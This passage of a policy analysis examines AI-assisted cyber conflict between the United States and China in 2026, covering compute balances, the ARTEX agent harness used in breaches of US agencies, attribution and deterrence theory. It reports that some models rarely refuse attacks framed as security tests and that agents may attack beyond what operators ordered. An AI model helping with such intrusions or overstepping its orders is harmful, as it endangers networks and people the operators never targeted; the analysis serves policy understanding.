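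Closing the gateways would not remove malware that is already inside. An attacker could set it to act at a certain time, or install an open-weight model on a machine in the victim's network, as Google suspects a Chinese group of doing. Such a model could keep working without an outside connection. Disconnection is therefore most useful against attacks that need constant control from abroad, and only for as long as the government is willing to accept the disruption.

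### Chen Yixin's warning about American models

Despite China's network controls, its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, still describes the country as vulnerable. He called the vulnerability of critical infrastructure "our biggest hidden risk" in an earlier article, according to Liu's *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure, state security chief warns*. In September 2025 he complained that certain countries were holding back China's technology industry and called this the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, according to Jiang's (2025) *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*.

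A year later, Chen was more specific. On September 13, 2026, the journal of China's internet regulator published his article listing six risks from AI. Political risks come first, such as easily produced rumors that could turn people against the Communist Party, followed by what he calls a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattack and defense. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI is making it much easier to find flaws and develop malware. Chen considers this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

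Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, adds that Chen didn't mention China's own hacking, and that he criticized foreign export controls and closed models. Chen has an interest in making the danger look large, since the control system he asks for would give his ministry more power. But his worry is reasonable, because both models are very good at finding flaws, and American companies and the American government decide who can use them.

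Western companies present these models as tools for defenders. But no Chinese organization is known to have access to Mythos, so from Beijing it looks like a weapon that a rival is sharing with its friends. A commentary in China-US Focus describes models like Mythos as a source of near-monopoly power, able to penetrate a country's finance, energy and defense systems. Americans could reasonably see 360's search for flaws the same way, because Chinese companies have to report the flaws they find to their government.

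The gap in models may not last, since Anthropic says GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos by the end of September. The gap in compute will last longer, though Chen's ministry is reportedly trying to narrow it. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) describes a working group under Chen that helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country.

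### The effort each side needs

The majority argument does not help China, because the attacker with the most compute it faces is the United States. By the cluster shares in the last section, the United States has about 5.3 times as much compute as China. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, the United States would have about 14.8 million.

Suppose an attacker puts 1% of its compute into hacking, both sides have equally good models, and one unit of defense offsets one unit of attack on China's network. If the American network has three times as many exposed systems, offsetting the same attack there takes three units of defense. The factor of three is an illustrative guess, since nobody has measured the two attack surfaces in a comparable way.

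| Defender | Attacker's compute at work | Defense needed | Share of defender's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if its surface were no larger than China's | 28,000 | 28,000 | 0.19% |
| United States, with three times the surface | 28,000 | 84,000 | 0.57% |
| China | 148,000 | 148,000 | 5.3% |

Having three times as many exposed systems triples the defensive effort the United States needs, but China still has to commit a share of its compute more than nine times as large as the American share. The two shares would be equal only if the American network had about 28 times as many exposed systems as China's. Shared software would raise that number. If half the defensive work consists of repairs that protect every system at once, tripling the number of systems only doubles the work, and the American share falls to about 0.38%.

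Having fewer exposed systems also helps less against an attacker who needs only one way in. If each exposed system has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, an attacker who can check all 3,000 systems has a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 systems, the chance is still 63%. China's controls might therefore reduce how much of the country an attacker could disrupt at once, but they are unlikely to keep out a capable spy agency. Each government has to assume the other can get into some of its networks, which could give both a reason for restraint.

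Central control may help China more by raising the share of compute it can mobilize. Beijing can order Alibaba to run security checks on a power company's software, while Washington mostly has to persuade or pay Amazon to do the same. But 5.3% of China's compute is 148,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the computing power of all the Nvidia H20s it bought legally. Companies already short of chips for training new models would have to give up that capacity.

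## The 2026 breaches of US agencies and the turn to deterrence

In the fall of 2026, hackers used ARTEX, an AI tool that anyone could download, to break into several US government networks. American officials now think hackers tied to China were most likely responsible, according to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026), which draws on a New York Times story of December 4. The United States has about five times as much compute as China, but this did not keep the hackers out. If having a majority of compute can't stop attacks by another great power, the alternative may be to deter it from attacking, which is how states have long dealt with each other's armies and missiles.

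### What the hackers reached

The breaches are embarrassing, but nobody has shown publicly that they did great damage.

| Agency | System | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, Office of the Director of National Intelligence, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | A system for analyzing public and commercial information | Some unclassified information exposed |
| FBI | National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use to share information about suspects | FBI investigating |
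| Agriculture Department | Internal applications | Some went offline |
| Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command | Not public | Hackers reportedly used ARTEX |

The CIA system was unclassified, although some headlines called it classified. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of an earlier New York Times story, reports that classified material was not at risk and that one person familiar with the breach considered it resolved. The data, some of which agencies buy from commercial vendors, could still be valuable because it can reveal a lot about people when combined with other records. If the hackers also saw analysts' searches, they may have learned what interests the CIA.

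The Defense Department case is less certain than the others. Stanciuc (2026), in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*, repeats a report from the news site Nextgov/FCW, and officials have not publicly tied the case to China. A national grounding of flights and a days-long outage at the National Security Agency added to public alarm in November, but officials said neither was a cyberattack.

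### ARTEX and its users

ARTEX is a harness, a program that connects an AI model to tools so that the model can act. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car. ARTEX has no model of its own and can use almost any, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, released ARTEX in July or August 2026 as a tool for defenders. In October he acknowledged that hackers had abused it, denied responsibility for their crimes and removed the code. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes a November 13 FBI warning that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still spreading. The security company Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. There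 may be fewer groups of hackers than panels, because one group can run several and some panels presumably belong to legitimate testers, but the count also leaves out every panel behind a firewall.

According to the FBI, governments and criminals both use ARTEX, mostly with Chinese models. The cheap DeepSeek Flash models are the most popular, partly because they rarely refuse requests presented as security tests. Microsoft has found several Chinese state-aligned groups among the users, including Salt Typhoon, which broke into American phone companies in 2024. Hackers have also used ARTEX against financial institutions in Japan and South Korea. Amazon found China-linked groups using it to steal keys to AI models, then using those keys to run the AI that searched for more. Officials and security specialists expect AI to strengthen both petty criminals and intelligence agencies, according to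 Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026).

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) is the best account of a state-backed group using ARTEX. It describes a Chinese group that used the tool with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the group targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, a European country's presidency and 19 organizations in the United States. CrowdStrike usually saw human hackers type up to 40 commands an hour, but it saw more than 1,500 an hour with ARTEX.

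The widely repeated figure of 140 successful break-ins, about 70% of the targets, includes cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the target was compromised. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity after the break-in at nine organizations. The two numbers can both be right, since a group that gets into 140 networks in 11 days may not have time to do much in most of them. People chose the targets and, when the agents reached a decision point, gave them written instructions.

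Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a campaign in which hackers attacked schools and universities in Africa and Latin America using a different free tool, CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand and then installed the agent, which took three to four days to reach the most powerful accounts on the network. The FBI, by contrast, has seen ARTEX users gain high-level access in under three hours. Removing ARTEX from the internet would not have solved the problem, because hackers already had similar tools.

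### Two hundred targets on about six chips

CrowdStrike's case allows a rough estimate of the compute such a campaign takes. In one intrusion, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $17 at the UK AI Security Institute's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If all 200 targets cost the same, the campaign cost about $3,300, enough to rent six H100s for 11 days at $2 an hour each.

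The estimate leaves out the other agents and the second model, and token prices are an imperfect measure of the number of chips used. But even if the estimate is 100 times too low, the group needed only about 600 H100s, fewer than the 750 a Chinese company can rent abroad without an American license.

The defenders had far more compute than the hackers and better models than DeepSeek, so according to the majority argument they should have won easily. The most likely explanation for their failure is that hardly any of that compute was defending the networks the group targeted. Neglect also helped the hackers. In a Greek government office, they used credentials from 2022 that staff had probably never changed.

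### Tracing an attack made with a shared tool

A government has to identify an attacker before it can punish them. In late November, investigators still did not know who had broken into the spy agencies' system. Two people familiar with the case told The New York Times that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China.

That sign is weak by itself. Suppose investigators initially put the chance that a Chinese state group was responsible at 50%. If 60% of Chinese state groups use ARTEX and 20% of other plausible attackers do, finding it raises that chance to 75%. If other hackers adopt ARTEX until they use it just as often, finding it leaves the chance at 50%. The original has a Chinese interface, but developers have since published it in other languages.

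Officials had become more confident by December, which suggests that they had better evidence by then. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, studied a server that the hackers appear to have rented, and intelligence agencies may have sources they won't discuss. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the newspaper that China's services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool. That makes China a plausible suspect but doesn't tie it to a particular break-in.

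Outsiders have little evidence to check. The officials spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

Amazon executives say that AI hacking tools leave recognizable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). Defenders can use these traces to identify and block a tool, but not to tell who used it, since thousands of people may have the same one. Language and working hours, two of the clues in Kaspersky's case, are also easy to fake. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware designed to look North Korean.

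The political scientist Joseph Nye pointed out that attribution has several audiences. A government must convince itself, and can use secret intelligence to do so. It may also have to convince the public and its allies, who want evidence they can see. The attacker knows who did it but doesn't know how much the victim knows. The US government may be sure enough that China was responsible to act against it in secret, and still be unable to persuade other countries to join sanctions.

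### Washington's response

The government's public response has been mostly reassurance, warnings and new appointments. Asked about the FBI breach on November 21, President Trump said, "I don't like that." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the next day that the FBI was dealing with its incident "in the ordinary course". Trump had also recently made Clayton acting national cyber director, so the official now coordinating the country's cyber defense also runs one of the agencies the hackers breached.

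Kirsten Davies, the White House's choice for permanent director, is waiting for Senate confirmation. The president has also nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. CISA has lost many staff to job cuts and has had no confirmed leader for nearly two years, AsiaOne reports. Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called the breaches "a call to action" and wants the administration to rebuild CISA.

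None of this threatens China with consequences. The government may be doing more in secret, and officials had only just become confident about who was responsible. But the calm tone fits a long American habit of treating spying on government networks as something states do to each other.

### Punishment and denial

Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) sets out the standard theory. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a response, such as sanctions, indictments or a counterattack. Deterrence by denial means making an attack so unlikely to succeed that it isn't worth trying.

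Put as a formula, an attack is worthwhile for the attacker if

p × B > K + a × P

where p is the chance of success, B is what success is worth, and K is the cost of trying. The chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker is a, and P is how much the punishment hurts. Denial lowers p or raises K. Punishment raises P, and better attribution raises a.

Cheap AI makes the cost of an attempt (K) very small, so denial works against automated attacks mainly by making them fail, and seldom by discouraging attackers. Suppose a break-in is worth $100,000 to a spy agency and costs $17 in compute. If nobody punishes the agency, the attack is worth trying unless its chance of success is below about 1 in 5,900. If each attempt also takes $1,000 of an operator's time, the threshold rises to about 1%. A defender who cuts the chance of success from 70% to 5% prevents most of the damage, but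 5% is still above both thresholds, so the agency will keep trying.

The less likely an attacker is to be identified, the harsher the punishment must be to deter them. With a 70% chance of success, the same attack has an expected value of about $70,000. If the attacker has a 50% chance of being identified and punished, the punishment must cost them more than about $140,000. At a 10% chance, it must cost them more than about $700,000. Shared tools like ARTEX push governments closer to the 10% case, where they have to threaten penalties that look out of proportion to any single break-in. Attackers may not believe such threats.

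Nye added two other ways to restrain states. One is entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker. Chinese exporters, for example, would suffer if a cyberattack wrecked the American economy. The other is norms against certain attacks, because a state that breaks them harms its reputation. He concluded that deterrence depends on who the attacker is and what it is trying to do, and that punishment plays a smaller part in deterring cyberattacks than nuclear ones. Both conclusions still hold, but neither entanglement nor concern for reputation did much to protect the CIA's system.

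### Constant contact instead of threats

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think deterrence is the wrong model for most cyber conflict. They argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that deterrence works when no one attacks, as with nuclear weapons, but on connected networks, states are in contact with each other's systems every day and new flaws keep appearing. Most intrusions are too small to justify a serious reprisal, but thousands of them can add up to a large strategic gain.

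Their alternative is persistent engagement, in which a state keeps up constant contact with its adversary instead of waiting for an attack and threatening to retaliate. It looks for the adversary's hackers on friendly networks, publishes their malware so that others can block it, and disrupts the servers they work from. If this works, the adversary has to spend time rebuilding that it could have spent on attacks. US Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018. On the day of that year's midterm elections, it cut the internet access of a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign.

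The seizure of QTFY's hacking platforms in August 2026 fits the same strategy, although the FBI acted under domestic law. If American spies broke into China's time service, as Beijing alleges, that would fit too. But Chinese groups tend to rebuild, and nobody has a good way to measure whether this cycle hurts China more than the United States.

Compute matters more in persistent engagement than in deterrence. Deterrence needs only one believable means of retaliation, while persistent engagement takes continuous work on a huge number of systems, and AI agents can do a growing part of that work. A country with five times the compute could sustain more of it than its rival if it chose to mobilize the chips. This is probably the most plausible way for the majority argument to survive against a great power, but it changes the claim to say that the majority would let the United States wear China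 down, not that it would leave China unable to attack.

### Is defense against a peer only deterrence?

Most methods that work on weaker attackers don't work on China. Anthropic could close the accounts of the group that used Claude in 2025, and Armenian police could at least detain the suspected leader of Black Basta. No foreign company can cut off a Chinese agency that runs a Chinese model on chips in China, and trying to destroy the data center would be an act of war. A state can also keep trying for years. On this view, only Beijing's expectation of the consequences protects an American power grid from a determined Chinese attack.

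Mutual vulnerability strengthens the case. China also depends on its networks, and the United States has far more compute to use against them.

The historical record fits this only loosely. Russian hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and no state is known to have done the same to the United States, which can hit back much harder. American agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had positioned itself inside US power, water and transport systems to disrupt them in a crisis. The group didn't use that access to disrupt them, perhaps because China feared retaliation, or perhaps because it had no reason to cause a blackout in peacetime.

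Espionage is the clearest exception. After hackers took the records of about 21 million people from the US government's personnel office in 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He added that the United States would have done the same if it could. A government that does the same thing can't credibly threaten severe punishment for it. The US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon's attacks in January 2025, but Microsoft found Salt Typhoon using ARTEX in 2026.

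Victims also get used to being attacked. In July 2026, officials and chipmakers in Taiwan told Lee in almost every meeting that government networks had faced 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024, or about 28 a second. They showed no sign of alarm. Deterrence needs a clear threshold for responding, which is hard to set when intrusion attempts are this frequent.

Deterrence has partly worked once. In 2015 President Obama threatened sanctions over the theft of trade secrets, and President Xi agreed that neither government would steal them for commercial gain. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese attacks on American firms for a while. But the decline had begun before the agreement, and China was reorganizing its military hackers at the same time, so the threat was only part of the cause. The agreement also did not restrict ordinary spying, and everything known about the 2026 breaches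 is ordinary spying.

Threats against Beijing or Moscow do little to deter criminal gangs, which have no territory or power grid to lose. A host state might rein in a gang to avoid punishment, but only if the victim can show that the state is responsible, and the legal standard for that is high. ARTEX makes responsibility harder to show because it gives ransomware gangs and intelligence services the same tool. A gang could set off a crisis between two states by breaking into the wrong network, and a state could disguise its own attacks as the work of criminals.

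AI agents could also take an attack further than anyone ordered. Deterrence depends on a government deciding how far to go and being able to stop when warned. ARTEX's agents can map which organizations trust each other and attack a weak supplier to reach the real target. An agent sent to steal a ministry's emails might therefore break into a hospital or a power company on the way. The victim sees only the intrusion and has to guess whether it is espionage or preparation for sabotage.

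CrowdStrike's transcripts are somewhat reassuring, since the operators still made the important decisions. But a person who supervises 200 attacks at once can't look closely at each of them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) also provides some experimental evidence that models escalate. Five models played the leaders of rival countries in simulated crises, and all five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and playing a national leader is very different from breaking into a mail server. The result is a reason to test current agents, but it is weak evidence of how often they would overstep in a real operation.

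Deterrence thus explains a good part of why great powers don't shut down each other's electricity, but very little about when they spy on each other's email. To protect its email, a state has to rely on keeping intruders out or making their work harder.

### How much good practice can prevent

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as hackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or resold access to better ones. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, according to CyberScoop. That finding is encouraging for denial, since good practice here means familiar measures such as installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login and removing old accounts.

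The known facts about ARTEX support this. The tool typically attacks through known flaws that the victim has not fixed, and the Greek office could have stopped its attackers by replacing its old credentials. "We know how to defend against this stuff," Meyers told ABC News. His company sells that defense, but the British agency, which does not, reached the same conclusion.

Preventing "nearly all" break-ins can still leave many when attacks are cheap. If good practice had prevented 95% of the 140 break-ins that CrowdStrike counted, the group would still have entered seven organizations in 11 days, and one of them might have been a foreign ministry. Good practice is also hard to apply everywhere, because a large government has thousands of systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has retired. The FBI says that ARTEX is good at finding these systems.

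The statement covers only attacks the agency had seen, which is its main limitation. ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, and Joe Lin, who runs the American hacking company Twenty, told Nextgov/FCW that ARTEX's users are "trading off on stealth" and depth for speed. The best state hackers can instead use a flaw that nobody else knows about, move slowly and stay hidden for years. Because such attackers appear less often in any agency's records, the British figure probably overstates how well good practice works against them.

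Patching could not protect the American laboratories that QTFY attacked in 2024, because the attacks used previously unknown flaws for which no patch existed. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded against a well-configured test network, although nobody was defending it, which suggests that the British assessment will eventually go out of date. If Chinese models reach Astra's level in 2027 and developers release the weights, the next version of ARTEX may find new flaws instead of relying on old ones.

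Good security practice still helps against the best attackers. It forces them to use rare flaws and skilled people on targets they could otherwise breach with a cheap tool, and every use of a secret flaw risks exposing it. Nye argued similarly in 2017 that better basic security would let governments concentrate on the most advanced threats. For the United States in late 2026, restaffing CISA and repairing neglected systems would probably prevent more break-ins than any threat it could make against Beijing.

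### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

One proposal would apply deterrence to AI development itself. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of an AI far beyond human ability could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and could go as far as bombing data centers.

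Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think the great powers are already in it, since AI projects are easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities and accept some inspection of each other's projects.

The main criticism is that nobody can tell when to strike. Unlike an unmistakable nuclear attack, progress toward a dangerous AI happens gradually inside a company's computers. A better training method might make a project dangerous without any visible change in its buildings or power use. A state could wait too long for certainty, or act on a rumor and start a war over an ordinary product. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens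 retaliation after an attack, whereas this proposal requires a state to strike first, and sabotage may only delay a project that can restart elsewhere.

The proposal also conflicts with deterrence by denial. It requires that each side can get into the other's AI projects, so a company that secured its systems against foreign spies would weaken the threat that is supposed to keep the peace. By this logic, poor security at OpenAI and Anthropic would reassure Beijing, but it would also let Beijing steal their models, and many ordinary criminals could exploit the same weaknesses.

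A state doesn't need many chips to sabotage a training run, and the state with the most compute has the most to lose. Suppose the United States could train a decisive model in six months, and that China, with a fifth of the compute and equally good methods, would need 30. China would have to delay the American project by two years to finish at the same time. IFP estimates that the United States has a 16 to 1 lead in training compute. At that ratio, China would need 96 months and would have to cause a delay of seven and a half years. One cyberattack is unlikely to do that, so a rival far behind in compute would have to attack repeatedly or choose something more destructive.
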